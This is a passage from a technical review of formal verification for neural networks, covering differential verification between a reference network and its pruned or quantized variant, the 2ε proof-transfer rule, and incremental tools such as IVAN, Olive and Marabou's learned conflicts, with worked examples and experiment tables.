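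The ACAS Xu proofs may also hold trivially, because the network may never reach the confidence threshold. TwoSafe found a sufficiently confident input for every other network, but none for ACAS Xu. If the scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as they did in the ReluDiff experiments, softmax can't give any of the five classes a confidence above about 0.40. The proofs at thresholds of 0.6 and higher would then be no evidence of robustness, and the nearly two hours of splitting would have shown only that the network never reaches those thresholds.

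### Splitting on the sign of the difference

RaVeN makes a single pass, so it leaves the problem unresolved when its bound is too loose. Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, runs RaVeN inside a branch-and-bound loop. SABRE splits on whether the difference between the two runs at a given neuron is positive or negative, whereas other tools would split on whether one neuron is on or off.

Suppose d ranges over [−1, 1] at a pair of unstable neurons. The difference z after the ReLUs lies between 0 and d, so the possible points (d, z) fill two triangles that touch at the origin. DiffPoly's slanted lines enclose both triangles in a parallelogram with twice their total area. Splitting at d = 0 puts each triangle in its own subproblem, where the lines z = 0 and z = d bound it exactly.

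The triangles remain because d alone doesn't determine z, so SABRE can fail to prove a true property even after splitting every pair. Splitting the individual ReLUs in both runs would eventually give an exact answer, but each pair would need two kinds of split instead of one.

In Fukuda and colleagues' small example, splitting an individual neuron gives an output difference of [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on the difference gives [−0.067, 0.15]. The second interval is presumably for one of the two cases. Swapping the runs turns one case into the other, so the other case should give [−0.15, 0.067]. Together the two cases would still cover [−0.15, 0.15], but each subproblem starts its next split from a tighter bound.

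SABRE chooses which neuron to split using the dual of the linear program, a second optimization problem whose value also bounds the output difference. That value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can estimate the effect of a split by recalculating a few terms. This takes much less computation than solving the program again for every candidate.

The experiments cover 817 global robustness problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. Every splitting method ran RaVeN first and continued only if RaVeN failed, so the last two columns count problems beyond those RaVeN solved. GTSRB is a set of traffic-sign images, and CIFAR is a set of small photographs.

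| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |
| All | 817 | 115 | 204 | 98 |

SABRE raised the number of solved problems from 115 to 319, but it wasn't faster than RaVeN. On the problems they solved, RaVeN used 1 to 10 percent of the time limit on average, and SABRE used 20 to 66 percent. About 500 problems remained unsolved.

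The choice of neuron matters too. SABRE added 116 problems when it picked differences at random, instead of 204. Splitting individual neurons with an informed choice added 98, but the random version's lead over it comes entirely from ACAS Xu and the two MNIST networks.

CIFAR is the exception, and the results there depend on ρ. When pixels could differ by 1/256 between the runs, SABRE added 5 problems and individual splitting added 16. At 2/256, SABRE added 10 and individual splitting 11, and at 3/256 they added 8 and 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences produce narrow difference bounds, so a sign split has little error to remove. They also say that the CIFAR network has many more unstable neurons than the others, which spreads the error over many small contributions.

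### What changed weights would add

These results show that ReLU error alone can make a verifier fail. RaVeN works with unchanged weights and keeps formulas for the differences, yet removing part of its ReLU error was enough to solve 204 of the 702 problems it had left unsolved.

This gain may not carry over to a reference network and its variant, because a changed weight adds the term (W′ − W)a, which depends on the neuron's value a and not on any earlier difference. Suppose a ranges over [0, 10] in both networks and an outgoing weight rises from 1 to 1.1. The contributions then differ by 0.1a, which can reach 1 even if the networks agree up to that point. A sign split doesn't help here because 0.1a is never negative. If the true difference reaches 1, no split can reduce it. If later layers cancel part of it, the verifier needs tighter constraints relating a to the other neurons, which splitting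 the input or individual neurons is more likely to provide.

Teuber and colleagues ruled out DiffPoly for their pruned networks because it assumes that every run uses the same network. The affine rule would need the weight-change term, but the ReLU rules could stay as they are because they depend only on the two values entering a pair of ReLUs. A tool like VeryDiff could therefore adopt sign splits.

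It is less clear that splitting on the sign of the difference would help. Quantization to 16 bits produces very small differences, and on CIFAR the sign splits did worst when the differences were smallest. Where pruning has removed a neuron, the difference after the ReLU can't be positive, so there is no sign to split on. Retrained variants are probably the most promising candidates, because their neurons mostly remain in place but can differ noticeably in either direction.

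## Certifying a compressed network from its original, and the reverse

An engineer usually wants to prove a property of the variant itself, for example that it recognizes a stop sign under every small change to the image. As explained earlier, a proof of this property for the reference carries over to the variant if the proven lead is more than twice the difference bound.

### The 2ε rule

Let class k lead each rival j by more than 2ε in the reference throughout a region, and let no output differ between the two networks by more than ε there. Then

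f′ₖ − f′ⱼ ≥ (fₖ − ε) − (fⱼ + ε) = (fₖ − fⱼ) − 2ε > 0,

so the variant chooses k too.

If the reference's lead is at least 0.9 and ε = 0.4, the variant's lead is at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which completes the proof. If ε = 0.5, the bound is only 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is too low to complete the proof because scores of 0.9 and 0 in the reference could have become 0.4 and 0.5 in the variant.

This failure doesn't show that the variant makes a mistake anywhere. The bound of 0.5 may be loose. Even if it is exact, the largest difference may occur at an input where the reference's lead is much larger than 0.9. The two scores may also change in the same direction. If both always rise by exactly 0.5, ε is 0.5 but the lead never changes.

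A verifier can reduce the last two problems. If it keeps formulas for the differences, it can subtract the rival's formula from the winner's and bound the change in the lead directly. It can also split the region and apply the rule to each part. Suppose the lead is at least 0.9 in one half, where ε is 0.3, and at least 1.5 in the other, where ε is 0.5. Over the whole region, the rule fails because the lead is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9, while 2ε is 1. Applied separately, it succeeds in both halves, because 0.9 exceeds 0.6 in the first and 1.5 exceeds 1 in the second.

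The reference's proof also has to include a number. A verifier that only reports "robust" has proved a lead above zero, and that isn't enough for any positive ε. Anyone who expects to compress a network later should record the proven lead. (On the inputs that it covers, a confidence threshold guarantees a lead too.)

### Proving the small network first

The rule works equally well in the other direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, propose verifying a pruned network and transferring the result to the original. They want the problem to fit on an Ising machine, which searches for good settings of a limited number of two-valued variables, called spins. Their encoding uses one spin for each unstable ReLU, so a pruned network is more likely to fit.

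Let τ be a bound on how far any output of the two networks can differ over the region. If the pruned network's lead is always above 2τ, the original is robust there. If the lead falls to −2τ or below at some input, the original isn't robust, though running that input through the original is a simpler check and doesn't require τ. The method can't decide cases in between, such as an image whose smallest lead in the pruned network is 0.8 when τ = 0.5.

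The paper gives a formula for τ. In the notation of the layer-by-layer error formula, it is the sum over all layers k of

‖W′ₖ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖ · ‖ΔWₖ‖ · Hₖ₋₁.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any one neuron, W′ is a weight matrix of the pruned network, and Hₖ₋₁ bounds the outputs of layer k − 1 in the original. As before, the formula propagates each weight change to the output, but it replaces every later weight matrix with a single number.

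An example shows what this loses. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1]. The original network's first layer has the neurons ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 5), and the second is always off. In each later hidden layer, one neuron adds the previous layer's two values, and the other adds them and subtracts 5, so it is also always off. The output adds the last two values. Pruning removes only the weight of 0.1, so the true difference between the two networks' outputs is 0.1x₂, which never exceeds 0.1 at any depth.

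The norm formula starts from 0.1 and doubles it at every later layer, because two weights of 1 enter each neuron. It gives τ = 0.4 with three layers of weights, 0.8 with four and 51.2 with ten. If this output were one score in a classifier with a lead of 0.9, the transfer would succeed with three layers and fail with four. Difference tracking gives a bound of 0.1 at every depth, because it accounts for the second neuron being off in both networks for these inputs.

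Norms also ignore signs, so weights of 1 and −1 count as 2 even where the differences would cancel. The product of the norms would shrink with depth if every norm were below 1, but that is unlikely in a wide layer, since 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 already add up to 10. The advantage of norms is that they can be calculated once and reused for every input region, with only the values of H changing.

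The transfer rule doesn't depend on this formula, so a verifier could get τ from difference tracking instead. That takes a pass through the large network, but the exhaustive search, usually the slow part, would still run on the small one. If one pass gives too loose a bound, the verifier has to split the region for both networks, and much of the time saved is lost. Heavier pruning makes the search easier but also increases τ. The paper's experiments test its encodings and search methods, so they don't show how often a pruned network's lead exceeds 2τ.

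A pruned network can also help to find violations. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) report in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* that Pham and colleagues searched a sparse network in place of a dense one, and that this worked well in verification tasks even without further training. Running the dense network once on any bad input found this way shows whether it is a violation there too. If the search finds none, a bound like τ is needed to conclude anything about the dense network.

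### Bounding quantization error

*QEBVerif* handles quantized activations as well as quantized weights. In its experiments, each activation has Q bits, with Q − 2 after the binary point. The quantized network rounds each activation to that precision and clips it to a range from 0 to just under 4.

Quantization changes both steps of ReluDiff's method. The affine step gains a rounding error of up to half a grid step, which is 0.125 with 4 bits and about 0.008 with 8. The activation step needs more cases because a quantized neuron has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Its range can lie in six positions relative to these limits, and the reference neuron has three states, so there are 18 cases instead of nine.

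In the paper's two-input example, quantizing both the weights and the activations produces a maximum error of 0.067 over one region, compared with 0.044 when only the weights are quantized. An analysis that ignored the quantization of activations could therefore wrongly certify that the deployed network stays within a tolerance of 0.05.

QEBVerif has an interval version and a slower symbolic version, which keeps formulas in terms of the inputs. The table shows how many of 150 tasks the symbolic version proved for each MNIST network, before any exact search. The tasks pair each of 30 images, whose pixels can change by up to 3 grey levels, with error tolerances of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

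| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, 8 bits | QEBVerif, 4 bits | QEBVerif, 6 bits | QEBVerif, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 64 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 1 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The first three rows isolate the effect of depth better than the VeryDiff experiments, because the layer width stays the same. With 4 bits, the average width of the difference interval roughly doubles each time layers are added, from 3.1 to 7.1 to 14.9. With 8 bits, it grows from 1.0 to 2.1 to 3.5. Part of this growth may reflect larger true differences, which the experiment doesn't measure.

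On ACAS Xu, difference tracking sometimes did worse than the naive comparison of separate bounds. For one network and the smallest input regions, the symbolic version proved all 25 tasks with 10 bits, while separate bounds proved none. With 4 bits, separate bounds proved 15 and the symbolic version proved none, with intervals averaging 145.7 wide compared with 0.70 for separate bounds. According to the paper, coarse rounding adds a large error at every layer and later layers magnify it, while the ceiling on each quantized neuron limits how wide the separate bounds can get. Both intervals are valid, so a tool could compute both and keep their overlap, which would take only a few seconds on these networks.

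The difference bounds on hidden neurons can also serve as extra constraints in the exact mixed-integer program that QEBVerif falls back on. The experiment covered 2,700 tasks, with an hour for each:

- Difference tracking alone proved 60 percent.
- Adding the exact program raised the share of settled tasks to 86 percent.
- Adding the hidden difference bounds to that program raised it to 89 percent, or 79 more tasks.

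The last two figures include violations as well as proofs, because the exact program can find both. The extra constraints helped on only some tasks, possibly because of how the solver directs its search.

A QEBVerif result for a classifier doesn't immediately support the 2ε rule, because the property covers only the predicted class's score, and another class's score could have risen by any amount. The difference analysis computes an interval for every output, so an engineer could get the others from the same pass, but the exact program would have to check each output as well. The tolerances are also an obstacle, since a proof at ε = 8 transfers only if the predicted class leads by more than 16 in the reference network.

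The bounds may still help in choosing how many bits to use. On the smallest MNIST network, the 8-bit variant had smaller errors than the 4-bit one and was robust in more of the 90 regions tested. The 8-bit variant's error barely changed as the regions grew, while the 4-bit variant's rose considerably. This comparison of two variants suggests a link between quantization error and robustness but can't establish one.

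### Certifying a share of the inputs

Li and colleagues' tool SimCert only has to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the input region's volume.

SimCert first tracks the difference with NeuroDiff's slanted bounds, using dummy neurons where pruning removed real ones. This produces a lower and an upper formula for the output difference, each a weighted sum of the inputs. SimCert then treats the inputs as independent random values and bounds the probability that the upper formula exceeds ε or the lower one falls below −ε. PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic tool for single networks, does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account:

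P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Here Z is the value of a formula, σ² is its variance, and M is the furthest Z can lie from its mean. A smaller variance makes the bound tighter, and the difference between two similar networks should vary little.

In the paper's example, x is uniform on [−1, 1], the lower formula is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper formula is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies 13.9 percent of the inputs and Bernstein's certifies 23.6 percent. At least 78 percent actually meet the tolerance, because the upper formula never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above about −0.56. This is easy to calculate exactly with a single input variable, and the inequalities become useful when there are many. Bernstein's inequality isn't always the better one. For the upper formula, it limits the chance of exceeding ε to at most 2.1 percent,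 while Hoeffding's limits it to at most 0.4 percent. Using the better inequality for each formula would certify 25.4 percent.

On images, SimCert searches for the largest radius at which it can still certify a given share. The radius is the most that each chosen pixel can change. The table covers a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, where 30 random pixels can change and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

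| Pruned | ε | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99% (Hoeffding) | Radius for 99.99% (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The tolerance rises with the amount of pruning, so the rows don't show how pruning affects the radius. Within each row, giving up the guarantee for every input and accepting exceptions on up to 0.01 percent of the region increases the radius by only 9 to 20 percent. SimCert's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality was larger on MNIST. With 15 variable pixels, SimCert raised the radius for 99.99 percent from 0.021 to 0.032 on a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.012 to 0.017 on one with four.

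The 99.99 percent is a proven minimum for the share of the region where the networks agree, not a confidence level for the certificate. The certificate doesn't identify the exceptions, and their share depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose the networks disagree only when a sensor reading lies in the top 0.01 percent of its range. Such readings are rare under a uniform distribution, but they occur often if the real sensor often saturates at its maximum.

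The 2ε rule therefore gives a weaker guarantee: if the reference leads by more than 2ε throughout the region, a certificate for all outputs proves that the variant chooses the same class on at least a share γ of the region. Ten separate certificates at 99.99 percent, one for each output, guarantee only 99.9 percent jointly, because the exceptions may fall on different inputs. SimCert's rule for pruning assumes that the remaining weights keep their old values, so a retrained variant would also need the usual terms for weight changes.

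### Verifying the compressed network by itself

Pruning can make a network easier to verify even without a reference network. If the inputs to an affine step vary by up to r in either direction, interval analysis bounds the variation in its outputs by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Setting weights to zero narrows these ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable. The verifier then makes fewer approximations and has fewer cases to split.

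Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested this on seven-layer convolutional networks. They used Beta-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that α,β-CROWN builds on, and allowed up to five minutes for each of 200 images. The table gives their results for the simplest pruning method, which removes the smallest weights. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN photos of house numbers.

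| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, adversarial training | all | 85.2% | 81.2% | 1.5% | 298 |
| | 3% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 39.0% | 86 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | all | 94.8% | 89.2% | 2.0% | 294 |
| | 3% | 92.3% | 84.4% | 31.0% | 188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | all | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
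| | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | all | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 6.7 |

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images, and certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. In the adversarially trained networks, pruning lowered accuracy under attack but greatly raised verified accuracy. So pruning made these networks' robustness much easier to prove, but probably didn't make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that a network whose neurons were all stable would be a single linear function, which could classify very little.

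With certified training, both kinds of accuracy rose but verification time barely changed, so the benefit in this case seems to come more from better training than from an easier proof.

These networks differ considerably from their originals because, in each round, the researchers removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. After 16 rounds, about 3 percent of the weights were left. The researchers also reported the best-verified network from each series. The results are therefore weak evidence about a network pruned once after training and then deployed. A difference bound between the first and last networks would probably be too large to transfer a proof.

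Lastruccio and colleagues found a similar effect in a different task. They trained more than 1,000 ReLU networks as stand-ins for slow engineering models. They then used mixed-integer programs, as QEBVerif does, to search for the inputs that gave the best output. Pruning made the search 10 to 10,000 times faster but moderately reduced accuracy. The programs became smaller, had fewer integer variables and started from tighter bounds on each neuron. This tightening accumulated across layers, so deep, narrow networks gained most. Verifiers that use the same kind of program should benefit too, although the best amount of pruning differed between the two problems.

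Retraining can undo some of the effect of pruning. Lastruccio and colleagues note that fine-tuning after pruning isn't always necessary and may even degrade performance, possibly because the remaining weights grow to replace the lost ones. For example, if a neuron has ten incoming weights of 0.1 and inputs between −1 and 1, its sum ranges over [−1, 1]. Removing five weights narrows the range to [−0.5, 0.5], but if retraining doubles the other five, the range returns to [−1, 1].

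Proving that a variant is equivalent to its reference requires the reference, but proving that the variant is robust does not. If the variant was heavily pruned and retrained, it makes sense to try direct verification first, because the difference bound is likely to be large and the variant may have few unstable neurons. The 2ε rule is more promising when the variant is lightly quantized and the reference took hours to verify. One difference bound can then transfer every sufficiently strong classification result already proved for the reference in the input region the bound covers. If the bound is too large, the reference's proof may still save time, because a verifier can reuse the search from that proof when it checks the variant directly.

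## IVAN: reusing the search from the reference network's proof

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ugare and colleagues, presents IVAN, which proves the original property directly for the variant. IVAN uses a record of how branch and bound divided the problem in the reference network's proof, and does not bound the difference between the two networks.

### The specification tree

The record is a binary tree, which Ugare and colleagues call a specification tree. Its root is the whole problem. Whenever the fast verifier fails on a node, it splits the node on a ReLU into two children, one where that ReLU is on and one where it is off. When the proof is finished, the leaves are the subproblems the verifier proved, and the other nodes are subproblems it failed to prove directly.

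The tree's labels refer only to neurons and their states, so the tree can be used for any network with the same layers. Every input turns each neuron either on or off, so the leaves together cover the whole input region in the variant too. If the verifier proves the property at every leaf using the variant's weights, the property holds for the variant. This is true even if the two networks aren't similar, since similarity affects only how much time IVAN saves.

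The variant needs matching neurons. If pruning has replaced a neuron with a dummy, splitting on that neuron is useless because its state no longer varies.

Ugare and colleagues suggest that the same idea could speed up differential verification itself. If an engineer uses a tool like ReluDiff to compare one reference network with several variants, the splits from the first comparison could serve as the starting point for the next.

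### Skipping the failed checks

The toy network from the beginning has the output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The verifier tried to prove y ≥ −0.1 on the whole region and failed, then split the second neuron and succeeded on both halves. The tree therefore has a root and two leaves.

Suppose retraining changes the second neuron's input to 1.05x₁ − x₂. On the whole region, the zonotope method now gives a lower bound of about −0.51, so a search from scratch would fail there again. IVAN skips that check and goes straight to the leaves:

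- If the second neuron is on, y = 2x₂ − 0.05x₁, which is at least −0.05.
- If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

This takes two checks instead of three. In general, a tree with n leaves has n − 1 failed checks above them. A search from scratch that builds the same tree needs 2n − 1 checks, and reuse needs n, so skipping the failed checks saves at most just under half of the total.

However, the variant may not need the same tree. If a leaf fails, IVAN splits it further, as usual. If the variant is easier to verify than the reference was, a search from scratch might succeed on the first check, while IVAN still has to check every leaf of the old tree.

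### Keeping the splits that helped

IVAN can save more than half of the checks by making the tree smaller. It first rates each split in the reference's proof by how much the split raised the verifier's lower bound, which must reach zero to prove the property. The rating uses the child whose bound rose less. If a split raises the bound from −7 to −1 in one child and to −6.9 in the other, its rating is only 0.1, because the second child is almost as hard as the problem before the split. A neuron's rating R is the average rating of all the splits on that neuron.

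One way to use these ratings is to start the variant's search from scratch but choose the splits in a better order. At each node, IVAN splits the neuron with the highest value of

αH + (1 − α)(R − θ).

Here H is the verifier's usual estimate of how much a split will help, α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the estimate gets, and θ is a threshold that separates good ratings from poor ones. In a test on one MNIST network, this reordering gave no speedup when θ was zero. (Subtracting the same θ from every rated neuron doesn't change their order, so it presumably matters only in comparison with neurons that the reference's proof never split.)

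Reordering doesn't combine easily with reuse, because the old tree already has its splits in a fixed order. IVAN therefore trims the tree first. It removes splits that had a poor rating and, for each one, keeps only the subtree below the child whose bound had changed less. The splits in that subtree now apply to the parent's whole problem, so the leaves still cover every case. However, each leaf may cover more inputs than before, which would make it harder to prove. If a leaf can't be proved, IVAN uses the new scores to choose the next split.

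Ugare and colleagues illustrate this on a network with four ReLUs, where the reference's proof produced a tree with nine nodes, five of them leaves. The first split had helped little. One of its children led to two leaves and the other to three, and IVAN keeps the subtree with three. For the variant, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Checks | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
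| Reusing the whole tree | 5 | 0 |
| Reordering only | 5 | 2 |
| Reusing the trimmed tree | 3 | 0 |

### A guarantee for changes to the last layer

When only the last layer's weights have changed, Ugare and colleagues can prove that the old tree still works, provided the change is small enough. Let the property be that a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights c, is at least zero, and let β be the lower bound on that sum that the reference's tree achieved. Let η be the greatest length of the vector entering the last layer, over the set that the verifier computed. If E is the matrix of weight changes and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the output vector moves by at most ‖E‖η. The weighted sum then moves by at most ‖c‖‖E‖η. The old tree therefore also proves the property for the variant if

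‖E‖ < |β| / (‖c‖η).

For example, suppose class A leads class B by at least 0.5 and η is 10. The property subtracts one score from the other, so ‖c‖ = √2, and the limit on ‖E‖ is about 0.035. With 100 neurons feeding two outputs, each of the 200 weights could change by about 0.0025.

The same argument applies to failures. If the reference's partly built trees all failed by a wide enough margin, they also fail for the variant. A search from scratch with the same splitting rule would then build the whole tree again, so the speedup from reuse is exactly the number of nodes divided by the number of leaves, or 1.8 in the example with nine nodes and five leaves.

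The proof relies on the last layer receiving the same vectors in both networks. Changing an earlier layer alters those vectors, the ranges of later neurons, and the verifier's approximations of their ReLUs. These effects can grow from layer to layer, as difference bounds do. The theorem also covers only reuse of the whole tree, and Ugare and colleagues leave a bound for the full version of IVAN to future work.

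The theorem can therefore apply when an engineer retrains only the last layer, but it doesn't cover quantization of the whole network. IVAN's proofs are sound in either case because it rechecks every leaf.

### Speedups for quantized networks

In the main experiment, Ugare and colleagues quantized five image classifiers to 16-bit and 8-bit integers and checked robustness around up to 100 images per network. The baseline was the same branch-and-bound verifier without reuse. A speedup below 1 means the method was slower than the baseline.

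| Network | 16 bits: reuse | 16 bits: reorder | 16 bits: IVAN | 8 bits: reuse | 8 bits: reorder | 8 bits: IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
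| CIFAR-10, deeper | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

IVAN gained less at 8 bits than at 16 on every network, as expected from the larger weight changes. Reuse alone made verification slower on the wider CIFAR-10 network at 8 bits. On the fully connected MNIST network, its speedup of 2.51 exceeds the limit of 2 that applies when both searches would build the same tree. For some of those problems, the reference's tree was presumably better than the one the baseline built from scratch.

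These speedups compare total running times, so a few hard problems largely determine them. On the fully connected MNIST network at 16 bits, 86 problems needed trees of at most five nodes, and IVAN reduced their total time only from 19 seconds to 18. On the other 12, it reduced the total from 160 seconds to 23. The largest speedup on a single problem was a factor of 43, from 76 seconds to 1.7. The baseline's tree for that problem had 345 nodes, while IVAN needed to check only the 14 leaves of its trimmed tree.

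The tree can record input splits as well as ReLU splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN used input splits and was 9.5 times as fast as its baseline at 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast at 8 bits.

### Larger weight changes

Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 percent and checked 100 properties for each network. They regard even the 2 percent change as larger overall than what quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually causes. The table gives IVAN's average speedups:

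| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 2 percent, the speedups were similar to those for 8-bit quantization. At 10 percent, IVAN was slower than the baseline on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues say this is because the variant's own tree no longer resembles the reference's, so the inherited splits are poor choices.

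This decline has a different cause from the decline in differential verification. IVAN depends on the same splits being useful in both networks, not on the outputs being close.

### Checking the likely counterexamples first

If the variant violates the property, one real counterexample ends the search, so it helps to start with the leaves most likely to contain one. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) already does this in a simple way, using a solver that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. If the reference had a counterexample, the method first searches the leaf that contained it, then the leaves the old search never reached, and finally those where the old search had ruled out a violation. As with IVAN, the savings depend on how much the network has changed.

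Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, rank all the leaves of the reference's tree. Their tool, Olive, uses two clues:

- **Depth.** A deep leaf has more of its ReLUs fixed, so the verifier approximates less there, and a suspected counterexample is more likely to be real.
- **Lower bound.** A leaf that the verifier only just proved for the reference is more likely to fail for the variant.

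The greedy version of Olive checks the deepest leaves first and, among equally deep ones, starts with the one that has the lowest bound. In the paper's small example, the reference's tree has four equally deep leaves with bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Olive starts with the leaf at 0.5 and finds a real counterexample in the variant on its first check. IVAN takes three checks to find one, and a search from scratch takes six.

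If the reference's tree is misleading, the greedy version can get stuck splitting the same leaf. A balanced version favours leaves that look promising but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. For a second variant in the example, the balanced version needs four checks and the greedy version six.

If the property holds, Olive has to check every leaf, so ranking them can't help. The experiments match this, with Olive usually faster than IVAN on problems with a counterexample and about as fast on the others.

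The experiments covered 1,445 problems on 15 variants of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Averaged over each variant's solved problems, IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as plain branch and bound. Olive did better on nearly all variants. On a two-layer MNIST network with 12 percent of its weights pruned, Olive's balanced version reached a speedup of 36, compared with 2.3 for IVAN. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of each input region so that the reference's tree would be fairly large, mostly 100 to 500 nodes. This makes sense for studying reuse, but the average speedup would probably be smaller on more ordinary problems.

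They also ran α,β-CROWN from scratch, and it was only 1 to 2.3 times as fast as plain branch and bound. The experiments ran on a machine with 60 virtual CPUs. Since α,β-CROWN normally gets much of its speed from a GPU, this comparison may understate how fast it can be.

### How much pruning is too much

Zhang and colleagues pruned two of the CIFAR-10 networks more heavily to find out when reuse stops helping. The table shows average speedups over plain branch and bound, using the balanced version of Olive:

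| Weights pruned | Base network: IVAN | Base network: Olive | Deeper network: IVAN | Deeper network: Olive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2.85 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The amount of pruning hardly matters up to 3 percent. At 12 percent, both tools take about 50 times as long as a search from scratch on the base network. On the MNIST networks, however, IVAN was still 2 to 3 times as fast as plain branch and bound with 12 percent pruning, so the limit depends on the network.

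Poorly chosen splits alone don't explain such a large slowdown. Perhaps heavy pruning made many of the problems easy, so that a search from scratch needed only a few checks. A tree with 100 to 500 nodes has roughly 50 to 250 leaves, and both incremental tools may have had to check them all. The two tools' identical figures fit this explanation, since the order of the leaves doesn't matter when a tool has to check every one.

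If so, checking the whole problem once before reusing the old tree would settle the easiest cases with one extra check. An engineer could also run a search from scratch alongside the incremental one and stop both as soon as either finishes, which at worst roughly doubles the computation.

Ranking subproblems can also help without a reference network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this ranking for verification from scratch and treats incremental verification as a separate direction.

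### Reusing learned conflicts

A verifier can also reuse facts from an earlier search. In March 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues) added this ability to Marabou. Whenever Marabou rules out a subproblem, it records a conflict, which is the combination of ReLU states that defined the subproblem. For example, a conflict might record that no input in the region violates the property while neuron 1 is on and neuron 4 is off.

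In later searches, a SAT solver (a program for problems with true-or-false variables) compares the stored conflicts with the current subproblem. Marabou skips the subproblem if it contains a whole conflict. If it contains all but one of the states in a conflict, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite state, so Marabou doesn't need to split on that neuron.

Elsaleh and colleagues prove that this is sound when the new problem refines the old one, meaning that both concern the same network, the new input region lies inside the old one, and the new set of forbidden outputs lies inside the old set. Any input that violated a stored conflict in the new problem would also have violated it in the old one, where the verifier had already shown that no such input exists.

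They tested three tasks that produce many related problems on one network:

- **Finding the largest radius** at which an MNIST network is still robust. A conflict found at one radius is valid at every smaller radius. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and Marabou solved 185 of 1,000 inputs instead of 160.
- **Splitting the input region** of hard problems, here for checking a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Each part inherits the conflicts of the region it came from. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.
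- **Explaining a classification** by finding a small set of pixels that is enough to fix the predicted class of a traffic sign. The average explanation shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels within the time limit, although the incremental version made faster progress after the first 20 seconds.

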